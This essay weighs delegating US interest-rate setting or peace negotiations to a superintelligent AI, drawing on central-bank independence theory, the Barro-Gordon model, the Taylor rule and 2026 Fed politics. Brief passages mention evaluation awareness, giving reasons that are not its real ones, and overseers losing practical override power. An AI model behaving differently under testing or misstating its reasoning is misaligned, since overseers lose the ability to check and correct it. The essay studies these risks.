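# Could a superintelligent AI be trusted to set interest rates or negotiate peace treaties?

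## What it means to hand a public decision to an AI

Governments often delegate decisions. A legislature that could vote on interest rates leaves them to a central bank, and a president who wants to end a war sends negotiators to work out the terms. In principle, an AI system could do either job. The hardest case is a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. It might do the job much better than any official, but officials might be unable to tell whether it had done so.

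### Interest rates and peace treaties

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets, and it influences what households and firms pay to borrow. In the United States, the twelve voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee decide it. On 28 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Kevin Warsh To Dedicate One Of Eight Fed Meetings From Next Year*, ten of them voted to keep it between 3.75% and 4%, while the other two wanted to raise it by a quarter of a percentage point.

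The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) reconsiders interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year, roughly six weeks apart, and publishes full minutes three weeks after each one, according to the Federal Reserve's *What is the FOMC and when does it meet?*. Rate votes will become slightly less frequent because Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, will devote one of the eight meetings in 2027 solely to strategy and expects to do the same with two in 2028, according to The Standard's *Fed's Warsh announces changes in how future FOMC meetings will go*. The committee can still act between meetings, as it did in early 2020 when the pandemic began.

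The committee also works toward a public numerical target, so outsiders can see when it misses. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2026) sets the goal at 2% inflation over the longer run, measured by a price index of what consumers buy. Earlier in 2026, Warsh acknowledged that inflation had stayed above target for more than five years, according to Financial Express' *US Fed holds rates steady as 3 policymakers dissent*. It is harder to tell who was at fault. The committee blamed supply shocks, above all in energy, and because its decisions affect prices only after a lag, a bad year may reflect an old mistake or no mistake at all. The committee sets no fixed goal for employment, the other half of its job, because the Federal Reserve accepts that nobody can directly measure the highest sustainable level of employment.

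A peace treaty is a single bargain between parties who have been trying to defeat each other. Each side sees much of what the other gains as a loss, and the two have not published a shared target in advance. Nobody can rerun the talks to see whether a different border would have held. A central bank that meets eight times a year makes eighty decisions in a decade, enough to compare its forecasts with events. A negotiator may have only one treaty, and historians may still be arguing about it a generation later. Mistakes in a treaty are also harder to undo. The FOMC can reverse a rate rise six weeks later, while an army that has given up a ridge may have to fight to get it back. But treaties have one check that rate decisions lack, because a state normally has to ratify a treaty its negotiators have signed before it becomes binding.

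### Delegation, and how much of it

Delegation means that one party, the principal, gives another, the agent, the power to make a decision that the principal would otherwise make. The agent works under a mandate, which is a written statement of its goal and limits. For US interest rates, the principal is Congress, the agent is the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), and the mandate is a statute that sets the goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates.

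That statute leaves a lot open. The 2% figure is the committee's judgement of what the statute requires, and when the goals for employment and inflation conflict, the committee decides how to balance them. Every mandate has gaps like these, and the agent fills them. Human officials mostly fill them sensibly because they share a background with the people who wrote the mandate. How an AI system fills them depends on its alignment, the degree to which it pursues the aims that people meant it to pursue.

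Peace talks add a complication if both governments ask the same AI to draw the border. An AI that bargains for one government is an ordinary agent, but a shared AI has two principals with opposed aims. Unless they first agree on a mandate, it has no definite aim to serve.

An AI system can also hold more or less authority over the same decision. In an advisory role, it recommends and a person or committee decides. With binding authority, its decision takes effect unless someone uses an override, which is the power to reverse or suspend the decision. An override has to exist in practice as well as in law. At the FOMC, an AI could suggest a rate to the members before they vote, set the rate itself while a majority of members could suspend it, or set the rate with no override.

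AI already has much more modest uses in government. The US government's America.gov portal, which opened in September 2026, uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer plain-language questions about public services, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The portal serves as a help desk and has not been given any policy decisions to make.

In practice, the boundaries between these arrangements are less clear than the definitions suggest. If a committee cannot follow an AI's reasoning but has always done well by accepting its advice, that advice becomes effectively binding without any change in the law. The power to override an AI can weaken in the same way, because someone has to know when to use it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubts that people could keep control once the gap in ability grew large enough. *Trump's superintelligence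 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that he has urged leaders to prevent a "handover" of society to AI. His doubt is more an intuition than an argument, but it bears on whether the middle arrangement, in which an AI decides and people can stop it, would be stable.

### What counts as a superintelligence

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces the idea of superintelligence to I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would dominate all human intellectual activities, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularised the term. Bostrom's definition covers social skills and general wisdom as well as science, which matters for tasks like diplomacy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard, met by an AI that can carry out any cognitive task a human can.

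*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) uses a similar definition and assumes that such a system will arrive, without arguing that this is likely. The question of delegation can be asked on the same assumption. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence is more capable than large organisations of people. That is arguably the better comparison for public decisions, since an AI that took over setting the policy rate would replace a committee and its staff of economists, and outdoing the best single economist might not be enough.

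In US official texts, "superintelligence" now has another meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House used the new term for America.gov. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term covers exactly what the old one covers in existing law, and that only Congress can change this. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives people have set, so even a simple inflation-forecasting program is included. An agency's announcement that it has adopted "Super Intelligence" therefore doesn't show how capable the system is.

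As of December 2026, AI systems are very strong in some areas. Genewein and colleagues report that this year AI systems proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The evaluation group METR found that the models of one leading developer, Anthropic, have been improving about 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025, though human researchers still control the process, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

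None of these systems is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, calls current abilities "spiky." He said in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* that the models are already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics but can still fall short on common sense. He thinks full superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out that there is no agreed threshold for deciding when it has arrived.

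The kinds of tasks AI does well matter more here than the date. It is easy to verify whether a proof is correct or whether a security flaw lets an intruder in. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that most AI tests use well-defined, easily verified tasks like these, while people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a finished job was done well. Setting interest rates partly resembles the test tasks, but making peace hardly does, so the most impressive results of 2026 are weak evidence of how well an AI would negotiate a treaty.

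### Why great intelligence is not omniscience

Some of the information a decision-maker needs does not exist yet, or nobody has collected it. According to ActionForex's *FOMC*, the FOMC cut rates in December 2025 without the third-quarter figures for economic output or the October and November figures for jobs and consumer prices, because a government shutdown had delayed them. A more intelligent committee could have learned more from the data it had, but not the results of a survey that no one had carried out.

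Chaos sets a different kind of limit on forecasting, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. The reach of a forecast therefore increases only with the logarithm of the precision of the initial measurements. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten days, and another thousandfold improvement adds about ten more. Weather behaves roughly like this. Heninger and Johnson write in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from the local climate record. They argue that the limit holds for any intelligence bound by physical law. They also think some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable for the same reason, though they don't claim to have shown this.

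Readers of their essay made the good point that a capable agent can choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. People cope with weather they can't forecast by building roofs, and a skilled pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. Another reader added that a chaotic system stays on course only while someone keeps steering it. If economies and wars are similarly chaotic, the reply applies better to setting interest rates, which can be adjusted every few weeks, than to writing a treaty that the parties sign once.

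People also respond to the decision itself. Asianet Newsable reported that on 28 October the yield on two-year US government bonds rose by up to five basis points after the FOMC held rates, then fell by as much as four while Warsh was explaining the new meeting calendar. Traders had taken a scheduling change as a hint about future rates. Warsh has stopped giving guidance about where rates are heading, partly because he wants to see how markets react to events without the Fed's commentary influencing them. An AI in his place would face the same difficulty, perhaps a worse one, since traders would study the system and try to anticipate its decisions. Warring parties would do the same, and they would have more reason to mislead it.

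### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of relying on someone without checking every step, while trustworthiness is a property of the agent being relied on. An agent is trustworthy in a given role if it is competent at the work and keeps to its mandate, even when nobody is watching.

People can trust an AI without good evidence that it is trustworthy. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* argues that the word "superintelligence" could affect how carefully people check a system's answers and how willing they are to let it act for them, even though the word gives no information about how well the system works. The article offers no measurements, but the worry is reasonable. Testing is the obvious remedy, but an AI system that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently.

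An AI that deserves trust can still fail if people don't trust it. A perfectly fair mediator is no use if one side believes the other controls it. Trust matters even for setting interest rates, because the Federal Reserve holds that firm public expectations of 2% inflation help to keep prices stable. If workers and firms doubted that an AI would stick to that target, it could have a harder time hitting it than a less able committee they trusted.

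Four questions make it possible to compare delegations as different as a rate decision and a border settlement.

1. What exactly did the principal hand over? It may have been a forecast, a recommendation, the choice of a rate or the choice of the goal, and official titles are a poor guide to which.
2. How could anyone tell whether the agent did it well? An inflation target gives a partial answer after a year or two. For a treaty, the absence of war may owe more to exhaustion than to the text.
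3. Who could overrule or replace the agent? The answer has to include whether they would notice in time, and whether anyone else could still do the job.
4. What happened when the parties disagreed with it? An agent's authority is hard to see while everyone likes its decisions. The two FOMC members who wanted higher rates in October lost the vote, and the rate stayed where it was. A government that dislikes a clause in a peace treaty can leave its troops in place.

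## Independent central banks: why governments gave up control of interest rates

Governments usually delegate a decision because someone else knows more or has more time, but they gave up control of interest rates because they did not trust themselves with it. A government that controls the policy rate can cut it before an election to create a short boom. Firms and workers know this, so they raise prices and demand higher wages even if the cut never comes.

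The worry is much older than the economic theory. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts recounts how Congress chose to limit its own power by moving the creation of money to a bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton, who pressed for a successor bank in 1791, thought that even a suspicion of political control would weaken the bank's credit.

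If the trouble is that nobody believes a promise, a cleverer decision-maker does not obviously help.

### The inflation-bias argument

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government announces that it will never build dams on a flood plain, hoping that nobody will build houses there. But people foresee that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build anyway. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make its promise believable because it will later gain by breaking it.

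*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983), by Robert Barro and David Gordon, applies the argument to inflation. Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more and output rises for a while. If everyone expected the inflation, wages already account for it and output doesn't change.

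Suppose the policymaker wants to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ½(π − π∗)² + (λ/2)(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

- π is actual inflation, π∗ is the target, and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed on wages.
- b is the extra output, in per cent, that each percentage point of surprise inflation brings.
- k is the extra output that politicians want, above the level the economy can sustain.
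- λ is the weight they put on output compared with inflation.

People form their expectations before the policymaker acts, so the policymaker takes πᵉ as given and chooses π. The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to π is zero:

(π − π∗) + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0

Solving for π gives the policymaker's best choice for any given expectation:

π = (π∗ + λb²πᵉ + λbk) / (1 + λb²)

Firms and workers can do this calculation too. They will not keep expecting an inflation rate that the policymaker is sure to exceed, so in equilibrium πᵉ equals π. The surprise term then drops out of the condition above, which leaves π = π∗ + λbk. Output does not rise, because b(π − πᵉ) is zero.

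With an inflation target of 2%, λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 2, equilibrium inflation is 2 + 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 3%. The losses show why the policymaker cannot just promise 2%.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the policymaker chooses | Output relative to the sustainable level | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 2.67% | +0.67% | 0.67 |
| 3% | 3% | 0 | 1.50 |
| 3% | 2% | −1% | 2.25 |

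If people believe the promise, the policymaker can cut the loss from 1 to 0.67 by breaking it, so people stop believing it. Expected inflation rises until it reaches 3%, where a further surprise would do more harm than good. By then, keeping the promise would cause a slump. This happens even though nobody is foolish or badly informed, and the term λbk does not depend on how well the policymaker can forecast.

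### Two remedies, and whether an AI would be a third

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If the banker's λ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, equilibrium inflation falls from 3% to 2.2%. The drawback is that this banker does less to protect output from shocks that occur after wages are set. If a shock would cut output by 3% without a policy response, a policymaker with λ = 0.5 lets inflation rise enough to limit the fall to 2%, while the banker with λ = 0.1 accepts a fall of 2.7%. Rogoff therefore wanted someone who was tougher on inflation than the public but still cared about output.

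Carl Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) changes the banker's pay but not the banker's preferences. The contract fines the banker a fixed amount for each percentage point of inflation. A fine of λbk, which is 1 in the example, exactly cancels the temptation to inflate. Average inflation falls to 2%, and the banker still responds to shocks as fully as before. New Zealand's 1989 central bank law came fairly close to this by allowing the government to dismiss the governor for missing an agreed target.

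But the government, which wanted the extra output, has to collect the fine. Bennett McCallum made this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), arguing that the contract only moves the commitment problem from the bank to whoever enforces it.

An AI with k fixed at zero looks better on paper than either remedy. Inflation would be on target, the AI could keep λ at 0.5 and respond fully to shocks, and no fines would be needed. But people may also be able to keep k at zero. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he had never encountered the temptation in office, because he and his colleagues aimed for a level of output the economy could sustain. If he was right, k was already close to zero at the Fed. An AI would then improve on the committee only if outsiders could be more certain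 of its k than of Blinder's, and today's language models have no setting for k that anyone can read.

McCallum's objection also applies to the AI. If the government can retrain it at will, the government's k is the one that matters. If people think there is a one-in-four chance that the government will quietly change k from 0 to 2 after they have agreed on wages, they will expect inflation of π∗ + ¼λbk, or 2.25%. If the government then leaves the system alone, the AI will choose about 2.08%, and output will be 0.17% below the sustainable level. So an AI with the right goal would still miss its target and cause a small slump, only because people were unsure who controlled it. If people were certain that the government would interfere, inflation would be back at 3%.

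The AI would therefore be a third remedy only if the government could not retrain it at will. This is harder to arrange for an AI than for a human governor, because replacing a governor is a public act that takes weeks or months, whereas a few engineers might secretly alter an AI's goal overnight. Making retraining impossible would also be a mistake, since the system would then keep any error in its mandate forever. Central bank laws avoid both extremes by letting a legislature change the goal slowly and in public while denying the executive the power to do it alone, and an AI would need a technical equivalent.

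### Does independence lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, compares sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Average inflation was about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment. The model predicts this pattern, since the bias raises inflation without raising output.

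Sixteen countries is a small sample, and they differ in more than their central banks. Adam Posen argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) that a strong financial sector opposed to inflation produces both central bank independence and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron, in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation once they accounted for factors such as openness to trade and public debt.

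Central banks can be less independent in practice than they are in law, which makes it harder to tell whether independence lowers inflation. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence did not predict inflation in developing countries, but how often governors lost their jobs did. But *More Effective than We Thought* (2020), by Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez, studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the bank more independence.

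Daron Acemoglu and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008). They found that central bank reforms had the most effect where constraints on politicians were moderate. Where constraints are weak, politicians ignore the new law, and where they are strong, there is less to fix. Turkey is an example of what can happen when constraints are weak. President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and pushed for lower rates. Inflation passed 80% in 2022, although energy prices were rising everywhere that year.

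In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel counted personal contacts between US presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. He used Richard Nixon's push for easier money before the 1972 election to identify which contacts amounted to pressure. He found that pressure raised prices persistently without raising output. This is probably the best evidence of cause and effect for the United States, though it relies heavily on one president. Together, the studies suggest that independence lowers inflation, but by less than the simple correlation implies and mainly where politicians respect it.

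### How elected politicians keep a hold

An independent central bank is still under some political control. Elected politicians usually choose its goal and its leaders, and the bank decides only interest rates.

In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England's rate-setting committee tries to hit it. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. This requirement doesn't guarantee that the Bank will meet the target. Inflation passed 11% in 2022, and the governor wrote several letters and kept his job. The Treasury also has an unusually clear override, a reserve power to direct the Bank on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances. Its order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve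 it, and no government has ever issued one.

The United States relies more on appointments and hearings. The president nominates the Fed's seven governors and the Senate confirms them, for staggered 14-year terms. They vote on the FOMC alongside presidents of regional reserve banks, whom the U.S. president does not appoint. Regular hearings began in 1975. In *The Origins of the Modern Era of the Federal Reserve*, the economist James Galbraith describes helping to run the first one as a young congressional staffer. He and his colleagues told members of the House Banking Committee to keep asking the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, for the Fed's secret internal forecasts. Burns held out until the early afternoon, then offered a personal forecast. The members asked whether it was consistent with his staff's, and after that he had little left to hide. The Fed soon published the internal forecasts.

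The trick worked because the staffers knew which question would trap him. Galbraith thinks overseers that competent have historically been rare, and they would be even rarer if the witness were a superintelligence.

American courts play almost no part in judging interest rate decisions. Conti-Brown and Wishnick point out in *Technocratic Pragmatism, Bureaucratic Expertise, and the Federal Reserve* that judges do not review the Fed's most important actions, which leaves most of the oversight to Congress. They concede that congressional hearings can be a partisan circus, but value the information that hearings bring out.

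European judges do more. The EU treaties make price stability the European Central Bank's main goal and forbid it to take instructions from governments, and only the member states acting together can change these rules. In the *Gauweiler* case of 2015, the EU's Court of Justice upheld a bond-buying plan that the bank had announced during the euro crisis. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court held that the bank had not shown that it had properly weighed the side effects of a later programme. That dispute ended after the bank released documents that the German parliament accepted. In both cases the judges mostly tested whether the bank had given adequate reasons. That kind of review could work for an AI only if the reasons it gave were its real ones and a judge could follow them.

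### When unelected people should decide

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for this kind of delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). In his view, a legislature should hand a policy to a fully independent agency only if:

- it can state the goal clearly, and the public's preferences about that goal are reasonably stable;
- politicians would have trouble committing to the goal themselves;
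- the agency's tools can be expected to work, and a community of experts exists outside the agency;
- the agency will not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses;
- the legislature is able to oversee the agency;
- society can reward the officials with enough esteem to keep them attached to their mandate.

Interest rates pass most of these tests, though every rate change moves money between savers and borrowers, and Tucker has to treat that as a side effect rather than a choice. Giving the job to a superintelligence would not change the goal or the commitment problem. It would struggle to meet the condition about outside experts, because economists at universities and banks can tell when the FOMC is making a mistake, but they might not be able to tell when a system far more capable than they are is making one. Tucker also relies on central bankers' desire for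 a good reputation, which is a doubtful way to bind an AI, because an AI's concern for its mandate would have to come from its training.

Conti-Brown and Wishnick would give a central bank more freedom than Tucker would. They want the Fed to experiment and build expertise in new areas such as cyber risk, provided it stays within the law, accepts closer oversight from Congress and is most cautious where its powers are most coercive. This seems sensible for an institution that learns slowly. An AI that could master a new field in an afternoon would test those limits much more often, so Tucker's narrow mandate looks safer for an AI.

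Leah Downey rejects more of the arrangement, arguing in *Our Money* (2025) that the economic benefits of central bank independence do not justify the harm it does to democracy. She thinks a legislature stays in charge of a policy only by regularly using its power over it, so she wants lawmakers to keep reconsidering who may create money and on what terms. She does not object to experts as such. Galbraith reports two of her findings that support her concern: the Fed under Ben Bernanke stretched the language of its mandate to fit the economic theory of the day, and one Fed official told Downey that Congress had simply got the economics wrong.

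One objection is that returning to the question often would bring back the commitment problem, since each return gives politicians a chance to raise k. Downey's point about lost practice still holds, because a legislature that had left interest rates to an AI for twenty years could no longer know how to write a better mandate, even if it still had every legal power to change the existing one.

### The American test of 2025 and 2026

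Until August 2025, no president had tried to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor. On 25 August, President Trump, who had been demanding lower rates, told Lisa Cook that he was removing her from a term that runs until 2038. He cited an allegation that she had described two homes as her primary residence in mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the board. Cook denies fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026), she calls the allegation a pretext for punishing her refusal to give in to pressure over rates.

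The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause". Lower courts kept Cook in office while she sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority ruled on the narrow ground that the president had not given Cook the notice and chance to answer required before removal. The justices also ruled that courts may review a president's claim to have cause, and that the for-cause protection is constitutional. They did not decide whether the mortgage allegation would be enough cause.

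According to the Supreme Court opinion, if any alleged misstep could justify removing a governor, fear of removal would influence every vote. An AI might have nothing to fear, but anyone who controlled its training could change its vote directly by retraining it, which is worse. The equivalent of the court's rule would require them to announce and explain any change to the AI's goal before making it.

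The protection is also unusual. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court held that presidents must generally be able to remove senior executive officials at will. The Congressional Research Service describes the Fed as the only exception so far, based on its resemblance to the early national banks. An official in another agency who was responsible for an AI's mandate would probably not have this protection.

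Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, was also a target. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of him over the cost of renovating two buildings. It dropped the inquiry after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's nominee to succeed him, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job for now* (2026). Powell then stayed on as an ordinary governor, apparently to deny Trump another seat to fill. These results depended on one senator and on Powell's stubbornness, not on any rule about independence.

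The nominee was Kevin Warsh, and Trump had made it clear while choosing him that he wanted rate cuts. But inflation rose from 2.4% in January to 4.2% in May, largely because the war with Iran raised oil prices, and it was still 3.4% in August, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026). The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Own Fed Chair Stuns Him With Humiliating Blow* reports that on 4 September, Trump threatened that unless the Fed cut rates, he would stop trade with countries that sell more to the United States than they buy from it. Twelve days later, the Fed raised rates by a quarter of a percentage point, its first increase since 2023 (Federal Reserve, 2026). All 12 voting members, including Warsh, supported the increase.

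Trump called the rate increase "a raise against Trump". Pringle (2026), in *It's a raise against Trump*, reports that Trump continued to support Warsh and blamed the other members. Trump also claimed to have told Warsh to vote with them because his vote would make no difference. He was right that one vote would not change the result. A president who wants to control the FOMC has to replace most of its twelve voting members, who leave at different times and some of whom he does not appoint. If a single AI system replaced the committee, a president would only have to change that system.

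A central bank can resist a president and still set the wrong rate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Banks in a Bind*, Posen, the sceptic of the 1990s, credited the committee with some independence but thought it was far behind on inflation and would need three more rises by about April 2027. He thought it prudent to skip a rise in October, just before the midterm elections, and the committee did hold rates that month. The two members who voted for an immediate rise were Beth Hammack and Cook herself, according to the German investor article *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026).

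Trump is now trying again to remove Cook. In October he set up a three-member committee, including his chief economic adviser, to report on whether there is cause. Cook has refused to attend its hearing, which the White House scheduled for 14 December. Her lawyer calls the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) notes that the June ruling leaves presidents room to dismiss governors if they establish cause more carefully.

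Trump has also kept up informal contact with Warsh. On 3 December he told reporters that Warsh had phoned him that morning to praise the economy, and again called for lower rates. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him to praise strong US* (2026) reports that earlier calls between them do not appear in the Fed's published calendars, whereas Powell disclosed several of his meetings with Trump. Forecasters still expect the committee to raise rates again on 9 December. If Trump succeeds in removing Cook, the Senate will have to confirm her replacement, and his party lost control of Congress in November.

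## Interest rates set by a written rule or a trained program

Unlike a central bank governor, a formula can't be threatened by a president. The economist Milton Friedman wanted to take people out of the job almost entirely by having the amount of money in the economy grow by the same percentage every year, whatever else was happening. Since this requires no judgement, he thought a computer could do it. In one of his last interviews, quoted in *Mac or PC?* (Mankiw, 2007), he suggested growth of 3% to 5% a year in a measure of money that includes most bank deposits. He accepted that a wise and talented manager would sometimes do better, but he thought this would be rare.

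Friedman also suggested that officials never took up the idea because it would lower their status. In remarks in the Cato Institute's *monetary policy structures*, he said the Fed would become "a modest accounting agency", and nobody would rank its chairman as the second most important person in the country.

### When central banks targeted money

Friedman's proposal depends on velocity, the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar. The growth rate of total spending is roughly the growth rate of money plus that of velocity. If velocity is steady and the money supply grows by 4%, spending grows by 4%. If the economy also produces 3% more goods, prices rise by about 1%.

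In October 1979, with inflation at about 12%, the Fed under Paul Volcker began targeting growth in the money supply and let interest rates move much more freely. Rates reached nearly 20%. By the end of 1982 inflation was below 4%, after a deep recession in which unemployment passed 10%.

The policy brought inflation down, but the relationship between money and spending became unreliable. Banks across the country had just begun paying interest on checking accounts, so people kept savings in them. Measured money grew faster than spending, and velocity, which had been rising for decades, fell. If velocity drops by 5% in a year, a computer that keeps money growing at 4% will let total spending shrink by about 1%. The Fed stopped relying on its main money target in late 1982. Britain had similar trouble in 1980, when its government aimed for 7% to 11% growth in a broad measure of money and got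 nearly 20%, yet inflation fell.

Meltzer (1993) points out that we should not expect people to hold the same amount of money relative to their income at the 20% interest rates of 1981 as at the 3% rates of 1993. He still prefers a rule to officials' discretion, provided the rule can adapt.

Friedman fairly complained that the Fed had let money growth swing wildly, so nobody had really tried his rule. But when money grew quickly in 1983, he warned that inflation would return, and it did not. In 2003 he told the Financial Times that targeting money had not been a success.

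### The Taylor rule

The best-known modern rule sets the interest rate directly. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula that is usually written like this:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

- i is the policy rate, in per cent.
- π is inflation, with a target of 2%.
- y is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain.
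- r* is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that would neither speed up the economy nor slow it down.

When inflation rises by one percentage point, the formula raises the policy rate by one and a half points. Borrowing therefore becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation, which slows the economy.

Taylor's rule depends on r*, the neutral real interest rate, which economists can't observe and have to infer from how the economy responded to past interest rates. Suppose inflation is 3% and the output gap is 1%. If r* is 2%, the figure Taylor used, the rule sets the policy rate at 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6%. If r* is 0.5%, closer to many estimates from the 2010s, the rule sets it at 4.5%.

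The same uncertainty affects current policy. With inflation at 3.4%, as it was in August 2026, and an output gap of zero, the formula gives 6.1% or 4.6%, depending on r*. Both are above the range of 3.75% to 4% that the FOMC kept in October, so by this measure the Fed's rate was too low, either by less than one percentage point or by more than two.

Taylor offered his formula as a guide, writing that such an equation was "practically impossible to follow mechanically". He later criticised the Fed for keeping rates too low after 2012. *Cluelessness about Strategy, Tactics and Discretion* (2015) replies that, by the rule's own logic, a higher rate would have lowered inflation, which was already below target, so following the formula would have meant missing the target by more. An AI whose mandate contained the formula would have to make that mistake. Giving the AI only the 2% target would let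 it avoid the mistake, but would also give it as much freedom over the rate as the FOMC has now.

### Why people's reactions can defeat a policy

Rules like these depend on patterns in past data continuing once policymakers rely on them. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that they often won't, because the patterns reflect how people behaved under the policies of the time, and people change their behavior when policy changes. This objection is now known as the Lucas critique.

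In the inflation-bias model, for example, a program might learn from past data that surprise inflation raises output, but that pattern would disappear once people came to expect the program to create inflation.

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, had made a related point a year earlier. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. In the 1970s, for example, the Bank penalised British banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. Banks and companies moved some of their lending into forms that the official figures left out. When the penalties ended in 1980, much of that lending reappeared in the figures, which is one reason Britain missed its money target so badly that year.

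A very intelligent decision-maker would know all this and could look for a policy that still worked after everyone had adjusted to it. But it would need to know how people behave under a policy that nobody has tried, which can't be fully learned from past data. Taylor (2013), in *Policymaking After Rational Expectations*, recalls that Lucas's work strengthened the case for rules. If people understand a policy and expect it to last, economists at least have a chance of working out how they will respond.

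Predictability can also make markets less stable. If investors learned that the AI always cut rates when share prices fell by 20%, they would take bigger risks, which would make such falls more likely. The AI could keep its method secret, but traders would infer much of it from its decisions. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to check whether the AI was keeping to its mandate.

### Programs that learned to set rates

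Some researchers have let a program find its own policy through reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a score after each one and gradually favours those that scored well. Nobody would let an untrained program experiment on a real economy, so researchers train it on a simulated economy built from past data.

Hinterlang and Tänzer were apparently the first to do this for interest rates, in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (2021). They fitted two simulated economies to US data from 1987 to 2007. One was linear, so a given change in interest rates always had the same effect, and the other was a neural network, in which the effect could vary with the state of the economy. The program chose a rate each quarter and lost points when inflation moved away from 2% or output from its sustainable level.

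In the neural-network economy, the best policy reduced the loss by more than 43% compared with the rates the Fed had set. In the linear economy the loss fell only from 1.91 to 1.80, or about 6%. The neural network fitted the past more closely, but in it, oddly, higher interest rates raised inflation when output was below its sustainable level. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that their sample may explain this, because in the 1990s output recovered while cheaper computers helped to bring inflation down. The Taylor rule did badly in the neural-network economy partly because of this effect, so some of the 43% may come from exploiting a coincidence.

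The trained policies also implied different values of r* in the two economies, 4.2% in the linear one and about 1.6% in the other. With those values, the policy rate in the earlier example would be 8.2% or 5.6%.

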